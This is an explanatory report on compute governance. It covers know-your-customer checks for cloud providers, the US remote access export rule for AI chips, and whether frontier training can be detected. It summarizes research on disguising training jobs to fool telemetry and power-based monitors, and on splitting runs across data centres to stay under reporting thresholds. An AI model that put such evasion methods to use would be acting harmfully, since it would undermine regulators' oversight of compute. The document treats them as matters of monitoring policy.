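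The companies would have had to pay for the checks, so they had an interest in finding them useless. Still, many of the complaints seem fair for ordinary accounts, because a hacker who needs one server for a week can use a stolen identity, while millions of honest customers hand over their details. The complaints are much less convincing for frontier training, where a provider has a few very large customers and already knows them from negotiating their contracts. The associations asked Commerce to handle the AI reports separately, which would have let it drop the universal checks and keep the reports.

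The objection that providers lack the necessary information is partly right. A provider knows how many chip-hours a customer uses, but would have to ask about the customer's security record. Letting providers rely on the customer's own certificate would solve that problem for them but give the government little protection against customers who lie.

AGORA still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The White House has continued the national emergency behind the 2021 order on customers' identities, so Commerce could still finish that half of the rule. Trump revoked the order behind the other half, which called for reports on AI training.

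### Identity checks with and without a list

Knowing a customer's identity doesn't restrict anyone unless some other rule says whom to refuse, and what the provider needs to find out depends on that rule:

| Rule | What the provider has to learn | Does the government publish names? |
|---|---|---|
| SDN List, with OFAC's 50 percent rule | The customer's name, and whether blocked parties own half of it or more | Yes, but not of every company they own |
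| Entity List, with the suspended Affiliates Rule | The customer's name, and whether listed parties own half of it or more | Yes, but not of every company they own |
| Headquarters test | Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | No |
| Training reports in the 2024 proposal | Whether the customer or an owner is foreign, and how large the run is | No |
| A limit on training that applies to everyone | Which accounts belong to the same customer, and how much compute they use in total | No |

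For the first two, KYC identifies the customer and its owners so that the provider can compare them with the list. Tewarie (2025) argues in *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* that exporters could not comply with the Affiliates Rule without tracing a foreign buyer to its ultimate beneficial owners.

Bank-style KYC checks can miss a customer's parent company. Both FinCEN's definition and the 2024 proposal count only individuals as beneficial owners, but parties on the Entity List are often companies. Suppose a company on the Entity List has thousands of small shareholders and owns all of a subsidiary in Singapore. No individual owns 25 percent, so the subsidiary might name only its local manager, as the person in control. The provider could collect everything the 2024 proposal required without learning about the parent. To support lists or a headquarters test,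 a scheme would need to ask for each company in the ownership chain.

Identity checks would also help enforce compute limits that apply to every developer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks in its proposed "Compute Pause Button", an international system for preventing any developer from training above a set amount of compute. Buyers of compute would have to identify themselves, while governments would track chips in a global registry and limit production and exports. Nobody would need to decide which developers are dangerous, but providers would still need to know their customers, because a developer could otherwise hide its total use by renting under several names. The plan depends on an international agreement that does not exist, and some of its other parts, such as chips that enforce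 a limit themselves, still need technical work.

The United States has meanwhile introduced KYC through chip sales, first with its conditions on some exports to China and then with the remote access rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes part of that rule as a "know your customer" component. Sellers now have to ask about a foreign data centre's customers. This gives the Malaysian provider, which the 2024 proposal would not have covered, a reason to find out who owns its customers, because it may not get its next chips without that information.

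## What does the US remote access rule of November 2026 require?

The Malaysian provider needs to know its customers because of section 744.24, which the remote access rule added to the EAR. This section requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The seller has to find out whether the data centre does this. The section doesn't list any Chinese company or forbid renting to one.

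BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, so it is already in force, but the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. According to the National Law Review, the rule tries to close three routes by which Chinese companies could get advanced chips: renting them, diverting them through a third country, or designing their own and paying a factory outside China to make them.

### When does a sale need a licence?

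Under section 744.24, a seller needs a licence when it knows that:

- advanced AI chips, or computers that contain them,
- are going to a data centre in any foreign country
- that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP
- to or for companies that meet the headquarters test.

The rule covers goods that BIS classifies under 3A090 (advanced chips, excluding high-bandwidth memory) and 4A090 (computers built around them), along with similar products, software and technology. A foreign-made product often falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value. According to Holland & Knight, that exception doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know of the restricted use. In that case, a server maker in Taiwan can't avoid the rule by putting NVIDIA's chips into its own machines.

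The rule covers data centres in Norway and Japan as well as Malaysia, but not those in the United States. Chinese AI companies are already looking for ways into American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious ties to China, industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal in a story carried by the Hindustan Times. Such a company would have to hide any ties to China to get around this rule in Europe, but not in the United States.

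The headquarters test for customers covers Macau and 24 arms-embargoed countries, including Afghanistan and Zimbabwe, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond customers who meet the test themselves. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also applies when a customer from somewhere else trains models for a company that meets the test, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Read literally, the last condition could cover a French developer that rents a large cluster in Norway, trains a model for its own purposes and then sells access to a company in Shanghai. BIS may not intend to go that far, but a cautious seller would have to ask.

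The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them "as a unified whole". Sites can be linked by a digital connection alone. A provider can't stay under the limit by putting half of a Chinese customer's chips in Johor and the other half in Jakarta if the two sites work as one. Unrelated sites appear to count separately, even if the same developer rents from both.

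### How much hardware is 12 million TPP?

BIS doesn't translate the threshold into chips, but the National Law Review has done so. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre that rents 757 H100s to a Chinese company provides 11,984,824 TPP, just under the limit. Renting out one more H100 would raise the total to 12,000,656 TPP, which is over the limit.

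NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and the company sells a rack called the GB200 NVL72 that joins 72 of them:

72 × 36,000 = 2,592,000

Four of these racks come to about 10.4 million TPP and five to about 13 million, so the fifth crosses the threshold.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
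| NVIDIA B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| NVIDIA GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| NVIDIA GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is low compared with both earlier standards and the needs of frontier training. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s at realistic speeds, and 757 H100s is less than 3 percent of that.

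The limit applies to how fast the chips can work, regardless of how long the customer keeps them. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for five years without crossing it, but not 800 for a week. Egan and Heim had proposed counting total operations, which is closer to what matters in training. But a seller can check BIS's threshold before any work begins by counting chips, without estimating how hard the customer will run them.

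### Two layers of checking

Suppose an American server maker receives an order for ten GB200 racks from a data centre in Norway. The destination alone doesn't require a licence, so whether the sale needs one depends on the data centre's customers. One is the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company, which already rents three racks, or about 7.8 million TPP. Another is a reseller in Paris, which also rents three racks and won't tell anyone who uses them. The other customers are Norwegian.

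Under a note to section 744.24, the server maker must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. The data centre can't provide enough of this information because the reseller won't disclose it. BIS therefore presumes that the server maker knows of a forbidden use, and the server maker must resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

In this example, the reseller's silence matters because its customers could be Chinese, in which case Chinese companies would be using six racks, or about 15.6 million TPP. Law firms describe the counting in different ways. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" covered by the rule receive, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten advises data centres to track the total for each customer group, and on that basis neither the subsidiary nor the reseller would be over the limit.

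If the data centre is over the limit, the section's wording seems to require a licence for any further covered chips it buys, including racks meant for a Norwegian hospital. This is because the condition concerns what the data centre is doing, and the section doesn't distinguish new chips from old ones.

Besides the customer's own address, the checks must establish whether people or companies in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries own or control the customer, directly or indirectly. Bank-style identity checks can stop at individuals who hold 25 percent of a company, but this requirement has no such threshold. It also covers control, which the 50 percent rules ignore. The National Law Review reports that BIS included ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

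The licence requirement depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, but the checks also cover ownership and control. For example, a founder in Shanghai might control a start-up whose headquarters really are in Singapore. Holland & Knight thinks the note adopts a broad reading of "ultimate parent" that takes control into account. Jones Day goes further and describes the restriction itself as covering companies that people in the embargoed countries own or control. Until BIS clarifies this, a seller who discovers the founder's control will probably treat the start-up as Chinese.

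The licence requirement depends on the seller's knowledge, so a seller that asked the right questions, received believable answers and kept the records should have a defence if a customer lied.

### After the chips arrive

A data centre also needs a licence if, after buying its chips, it takes on enough restricted customers to cross the threshold. WilmerHale explains that this applies to anyone who has the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. The rule does not exempt foreign data centres that American companies run.

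Sellers that ship covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's permission, and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The seller's responsibility for later changes is less clear. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) suggests that suppliers should have procedures for detecting such changes after delivery.

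Data centres that were already renting "significant" compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" here, although BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't said what happens to a data centre that applies in time and hears nothing. Those that carry on without a licence risk "future export restrictions", which could hurt a company that buys new chips every year but would matter much less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

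The grace period for deliveries is shorter. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives December 21, 2026 as the deadline for completing qualifying shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

### Will BIS grant licences?

BIS will decide applications under section 744.24 case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. But when a Chinese company applies to buy the most advanced chips, officials presume denial. The chips are therefore still easier to rent than to buy, at least on paper. Egan and Heim argued for this difference in 2023.

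BIS hasn't published the factors it will consider in its case-by-case review, so it is hard to know how useful applying will be. If it refuses nearly every application, the review will amount to a ban. If it approves most of them, the rule will mainly be a way to collect information about who rents what.

### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". This is a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, software or other new content.

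The supplier has to send BIS a report that identifies the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made. The law firm Katten found a passage in BIS's explanation of the rule that contradicts the exemption. According to that passage, data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

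The exemption makes commercial sense, since several large Chinese internet companies run shops or social networks, and the US government wasn't worried about ranking videos. But whether it applies depends on how the customer uses the rented machines. A company could use the same chips for recommendations during the day and to train a language model at night. The word "exclusively" rules this out, but a cloud provider normally can't look at its customer's code or data, so it would have to judge from the pattern of use or trust what the customer says.

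### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. BIS believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone there may pass the chips on to a forbidden user. BIS can add more countries later. Sellers need a licence to ship such chips to about 45 countries, including these five, according to The Legal 500.

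Officials will again decide case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls and how well its government works with BIS.

Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries don't need this licence, but the supplier must report each sale by the first business day of the following month. The report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any other end users, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This exclusion covers only the destination-based licence, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it rents too much to Chinese companies.

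The rules for the United Arab Emirates are less strict. Most transfers there need a licence, but officials presume they will approve the application. No licence is needed if the recipient and every end user are on BIS's list of approved companies, though those companies must still comply with section 744.24.

### Did BIS restrict rentals in 2023?

BIS says some of these rentals already needed a licence under section 744.23(a)(3), which covers chips supplied "for an entity" that meets the headquarters test. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that this section "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. BIS also applies it when such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the total compute.

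This older test measures something different from the new one, so a data centre can fail either without failing the other:

| Data centre | H100s one Chinese company rents | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of total compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 60 (about 0.9 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 500 (about 7.9 million TPP) | No | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (about 15.8 million TPP) | Yes | No |
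| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 (about 95 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |

The older test is a poor way to limit frontier training, because it covers a customer with 60 chips but not one with 1,000. It fits better with the idea behind section 744.23, that someone may buy chips nominally for a data centre but really for one Chinese company.

Critics object that BIS is changing the rules for deals that companies have already made. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the restriction had existed for years without anyone seeing it. The critics' best evidence is a passage that BIS published in October 2023, the month it issued the rule it now relies on. *Throwing Away The Toaster*, a 2025 Mondaq commentary, quotes the passage, in which BIS wrote that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing power and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". BIS is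 unlikely to have written this if it thought it had just restricted such rentals.

BIS has a partial answer, because "for an entity" naturally covers more than deliveries "to" one, and the 2023 passage could refer to renting in general rather than to a data centre that mainly serves one Chinese company. But BIS could have told exporters about this distinction in 2023, and the sources that support its reading all date from 2026.

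Guidance from May 2026 doesn't settle the matter. According to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*, BIS let data centre operators keep using their chips only if their activities were otherwise "consistent with the EAR". If BIS is right about the older section, a data centre that mainly served a Chinese company never qualified to keep using its chips.

Some in the industry were using the same 50 percent threshold shortly before the rule came out. In early November NVIDIA told data centre operators that non-Chinese companies had to make up 51 percent of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. NVIDIA may have known how BIS read the older section, or may have chosen a majority as an obvious threshold.

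If a company with earlier deals accepts BIS's invitation to report itself, it gives BIS evidence of a violation that a court might not recognise. But a company that stays silent may look worse if BIS finds out later. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

### A rule that names no one

Section 744.24 is a form of transaction screening, although it begins with a class of customers. If a customer meets the headquarters test, whether a sale needs a licence still depends on the goods, the data centre, the amount of computing power and, because of the recommender exemption, the use.

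The rule still lets BIS single out particular parties by sending a company a letter saying it needs a licence to supply specified items to certain persons or destinations. This resembles a listing, except that BIS can send the letter to one seller without telling the rest of the market.

When BIS publishes names in this area, they are mostly those of companies it trusts, such as the approved recipients in the Emirates. A seller can check a list of approved companies as easily as a list of forbidden ones. But under the Entity List, a company that nobody has assessed can buy freely until officials add it, whereas in the Emirates it needs a licence until officials approve it.

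### What happened in the first weeks?

The rule affected lenders and chip suppliers almost immediately. Much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent in Asia comes from "neoclouds", young companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. One of them, Aolani Cloud of Singapore, was asking banks to join a $480 million loan for NVIDIA chips, which it planned to install in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

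The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* reports that bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out of the loan or not joining it, and that some privately described it as dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its financing partners to comply. The project needs a licence because of its location, and probably also because of its customer, since $480 million buys far more than 758 H100s.

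Other borrowers faced only one of these problems. The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) describes Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Nokia and NVIDIA are developing together. Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but hadn't drawn any of it by early December. Citigroup, ING and other lenders were asking whether it could lawfully bring the chips to Indonesia. It needs a licence to do so, whoever its customers are.

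PaleBlueDot, a California company, wants about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. South Korea isn't one of the five countries, so lenders doubt the project because of section 744.24. Xiaohongshu could perhaps use the recommender exemption, but only if it used the chips only for recommendations.

Under this rule, banks can leave the judgment about a transaction to BIS and ask to see its decision. They once argued that they couldn't judge for themselves whether a pump was going to a weapons programme. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may require borrowers to show a US licence before drawing on a loan to buy chips. He also expects data centre operators to ask who will use the computing power and to make customers report changes of ownership. Dechert warns lenders that a licensing problem can reduce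 the value of their collateral as well as the borrower's income.

Chip sellers were even more cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* summarises a Financial Times report that NVIDIA told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* cites a CNBC report that sellers of NVIDIA's chips were refusing any neocloud that rented even part of its capacity to Chinese companies. The rule doesn't require this, because outside the countries where every sale needs a licence, a data centre may rent hundreds of H100s to Chinese customers without one. But a seller that refuses all such neoclouds doesn't have to count TPP or trust anyone's customer records.

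Leon adds that rental prices for B300 chips fell by about 7 percent in a month as providers in Asia offered their servers to American customers instead. The fall is consistent with Chinese demand leaving the market, but one month of prices is weak evidence.

Most of these reports rely on unnamed bankers and executives. They show that funding and deliveries of new chips stopped, but not yet that Chinese developers lost access to chips they were already renting. Data centres may keep providing those chips until the 90 days end. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Wall Street Journal that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access".

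Data centres that want to apply for a licence have had little help. According to Tom's Hardware, one cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that the deadline was approaching and nobody had explained how to apply. As of December 5, BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) listed no guidance on the rule, or amendment to it, after the November 16 announcement.

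## Can identity checks find and limit frontier training?

To find a forbidden training run, a provider has to know who the customer is, how much compute it uses and what it is doing with that compute. Know-your-customer checks establish only the customer's identity. Heim and colleagues call measuring the amount of compute "compute accounting" and identifying the kind of job "workload classification". A provider may be better at some of these tasks than others, and rules differ in which they rely on. Applying BIS's remote access rule requires knowing the customer's identity and the speed of its chips. The training reports in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would also have required a provider to know what the chips were doing.

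### What can a cloud provider see?

Heim and colleagues list what providers can observe and how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, login locations | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
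| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Does not apply |

Identifying details are the easiest for a customer to fake, and records of its compute use are the hardest. A shell company can name a false owner, but it can't make the provider's billing system record 100 chips when it uses 10,000.

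Some providers go beyond the usual privacy terms and sell "confidential computing", which, according to Egan and Heim, makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's work. The provider still knows how many chips it has assigned to the customer and for how long, so confidential computing hides the type of work much better than the amount. The same hardware could eventually let a customer prove one fact about a run, such as whether it used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

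Frontier training is hard to overlook, even without seeing the code. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular traffic between machines and exchange little data with the internet.

### Can it tell training from other work?

Developers also use AI chips for inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Training and inference leave different physical traces. In training, a chip computes the model's output and then makes a "backward pass" to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations as computing the output. In a large training run, thousands of chips do this in step and pause together to exchange results.

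In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on nine models of chip and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time. They then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier in response. Accuracy averaged 95.2 percent on kinds of disguise the classifier hadn't been trained on, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest jobs.

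The method suits cloud providers because they take the readings from the host machine, and customers control only their own software. But the tests used at most eight chips at a time, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

Even a small error rate can make most alarms false when few customers are training models. The classifier caught 98.9 percent of training jobs but wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other jobs. If ten of a provider's 1,000 customers were training models, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the ten and about 30 of the other 990, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues had already warned that an error rate of 5 percent might be too high if each alarm meant a report to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and following up when the classifier is unsure. Checking only the largest customers would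 also reduce false alarms.

A government that distrusts the provider as well as the customer needs measurements that the provider can't alter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used an external probe to measure the power going into a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, using five seconds of data each time.

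In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied detection using a meter on a whole facility's power supply, because putting a probe on every chip would be impractical. Training makes the power rise and fall about once a second, as chips alternate between computing and communicating. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method caught at least 96 percent of runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. The disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute for the same training result. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

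*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and then learns from the attempts that scored best. Producing the attempts is inference. In one project described by the research institute Epoch AI in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), inference used four times as much compute as updating the model. A provider that saw only the inference could be hosting most of a training project's compute without knowing it.

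BIS mostly avoids this problem by counting all the compute that restricted companies can access, whatever they do with it. But there is an exemption for recommender systems, and to apply it a provider would have to tell one kind of model from another. Telling training from inference wouldn't help, because companies train recommender systems too. Heim and colleagues cite researchers who distinguished ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy, but those researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data centre would have.

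### How far below the frontier is BIS's threshold?

BIS's limit of 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s just exceed, measures how fast chips can work. Most laws on AI training count total operations instead. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main figures: 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and in Biden's revoked executive order. To compare the two kinds of threshold, suppose a customer runs 758 H100s for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 16-bit precision. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 40 percent of it:

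758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one forty-third of 10²⁶.

Training at lower precision narrows the gap. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both precisions, but the laws count operations regardless of precision. If the customer could do all its training at 8 bits and 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or one twenty-first of 10²⁶. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can also work at 4 bits, and 12 million TPP would then yield about 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the EU's threshold. Real runs mix precisions, so these are upper estimates.

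The table shows how long 758 H100s would take to match some known models and legal thresholds. It uses Rahman's training figures, which for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Target | Operations | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 127 days | 64 days |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 386 days | 193 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
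| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 years | 3.5 years |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

A Chinese company that stays just under BIS's limit therefore can't train a frontier model fast enough to be useful. But it could repeat the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from December 2024, in about four months. Training methods have improved since then, so the same compute would probably produce a better model today.

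The wide gap gives BIS a margin for error. Even if a provider undercounted a customer's chips by a factor of ten, the customer would still be well short of frontier scale. But many more customers need checking than under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the rental price Heim and Egan estimated for a run of that size, the 90-day job on 758 H100s would cost about $8 million, which many companies can afford.

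### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

Any reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay under it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by dividing their money among several accounts or days. The term "structuring" comes from this practice, which Congress later made a crime.

An AI developer could split a training run by saving the unfinished model and continuing elsewhere, or by training in several places at once. Which method keeps the developer under a limit depends on what the limit measures. A developer could get around a limit on total operations by moving between providers, because each provider sees only part of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well. BIS's limit already counts the rate, so moving doesn't help. To stay under it, a developer would have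 to use many smaller groups of chips at the same time.

Slow links between data centres used to make it impractical to split a training run across them, because chips in a standard run exchange results after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. According to Epoch AI, one such method, DiLoCo, worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges and only a small loss of quality, cutting data traffic by a factor of about 500.

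In 2026 a Google DeepMind team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard (2026) points out in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that data centres can get these speeds without building new lines. The team also mixed different generations of chips in a single run without losing performance. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the open internet. It was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in a single cluster, although one of those models was Meta's Llama 2, from 2023.

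Models trained over the internet are still far from the frontier. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models overall. The compute used for internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, and for frontier training about 5-fold, so internet training would catch up in roughly five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that internet projects would gather enough compute to do so this decade.

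Splitting also wastes compute. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the compute by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster. Rahman's simulations also suggest that splitting is feasible but costs rise steeply as training runs approach 10²⁶ operations.

For a restricted Chinese developer, finding enough providers may be harder than the engineering. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 16 bits, it would need at least 43 unconnected data centres, each renting it nearly the maximum, and more to make up for the losses from splitting the work. It would have to pass or get around an identity check at each one. But a developer with more modest aims could exceed the EU's threshold with five such data centres, which could together perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, before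 any losses.

### How could providers detect a split run?

BIS counts linked sites together, which deals with the simplest case, where one company connects its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible training run of this kind, using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres.

The count is less useful when the customer itself links unrelated data centres. The combined sites might meet BIS's definition of "linked", but neither operator would know about the other. Each could look for regular exchanges of data with outside addresses, but these may be infrequent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that sites in one training run over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It concludes that providers will find split runs hard to detect unless they share information.

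Egan and Heim had proposed such sharing in 2023. They thought American antitrust law might restrict what competitors can tell each other about customers, but that the government could solve this with guidance or legislation. US authorities had already said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Providers could also use private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

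The most optimistic assessment comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They propose that providers report every large job to a central body, which would look for jobs that fit together. Their argument depends on several assumptions:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training;
- providers record each job's chips, hours, power use and data traffic;
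- providers know their customers;
- providers share this information with each other or a central body;
- developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

The deadline helps because Seferis and Fist count the method as a success if it makes hidden training take a developer three years or more, by which time the frontier will have moved on.

Most of these assumptions are reasonable for the large American cloud companies. They are less reasonable for Southeast Asia, where much of the capacity belongs to young neoclouds and data centre operators that might not report to an American regulator. No central body exists, and BIS hasn't announced any system for comparing the records that sellers keep on data centres' customer checks. The plan needs accurate identities, because if a developer used a different company name at each provider, the central body would have to match the jobs by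 their technical features alone. Each provider also has to be able to recognise training, even when the customer has disguised it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if these measures fell short, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size threshold for monitoring, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Lowering the size threshold would make monitoring harder and more intrusive, and skilled opponents might still fool the internet providers.

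### How much would losing rented compute slow Chinese developers?

Even perfect identity checks matter only if Chinese developers depend on rented compute. In November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published a model of China's compute supply in which chips rented abroad make up an estimated fifth of the total. Their share rises to about a third of the compute that can train the most advanced AI models, because the rented chips sit in larger clusters than most domestic ones. This third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

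ChinaTalk measures the remote access rule's effect by how many months later Chinese companies reach a given amount of frontier compute than they would have without the rule. The delay by the end of 2028 is slightly more than a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops.

How much the rule stops depends on how much of the rented compute it legally covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much leaks through intermediaries. As an illustration, suppose the rule covers 95 percent, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and 30 percent of the remainder leaks:

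0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.53

Stopping 53 percent would cause a delay of about six months. If a generous reading of the recommender exemption cut coverage to 50 percent and half of the remainder leaked, the rule would stop 20 percent, and the delay would be a little over two months. These inputs are invented, but they show why ChinaTalk attributes about half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about the rule's reach.

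The exemption could well matter that much. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform. That company is probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk, and ByteDance could argue that many of its chips recommend videos. Leakage is also a serious possibility. The US government is criminally investigating Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed arranged for chips worth billions to go to China.

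Checks should be easier because the industry is concentrated. Among foreign sites with Chinese tenants that Epoch AI tracks, three in Johor hold about 94 percent of the compute. Officials who knew who was using those three sites would know about most of the visible rented supply. But the count wouldn't include hidden or smaller sites.

The model also counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, on the assumption that frontier training needs large clusters, so it would miss compute that a developer pieced together from smaller ones. It measures compute, not the quality of AI models. ChinaTalk, which supports the rule, calls its numbers illustrative. In April it estimated that rented compute made up more than a third of all Chinese compute, while its current estimate is a fifth. The new figure comes from a new model, so the difference doesn't mean that Chinese companies are renting less.

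Judging by other figures, renting at least appears to have been important and growing. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected large Chinese cloud companies to double the capacity they lease overseas to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented supply, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

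### What can developers use instead?

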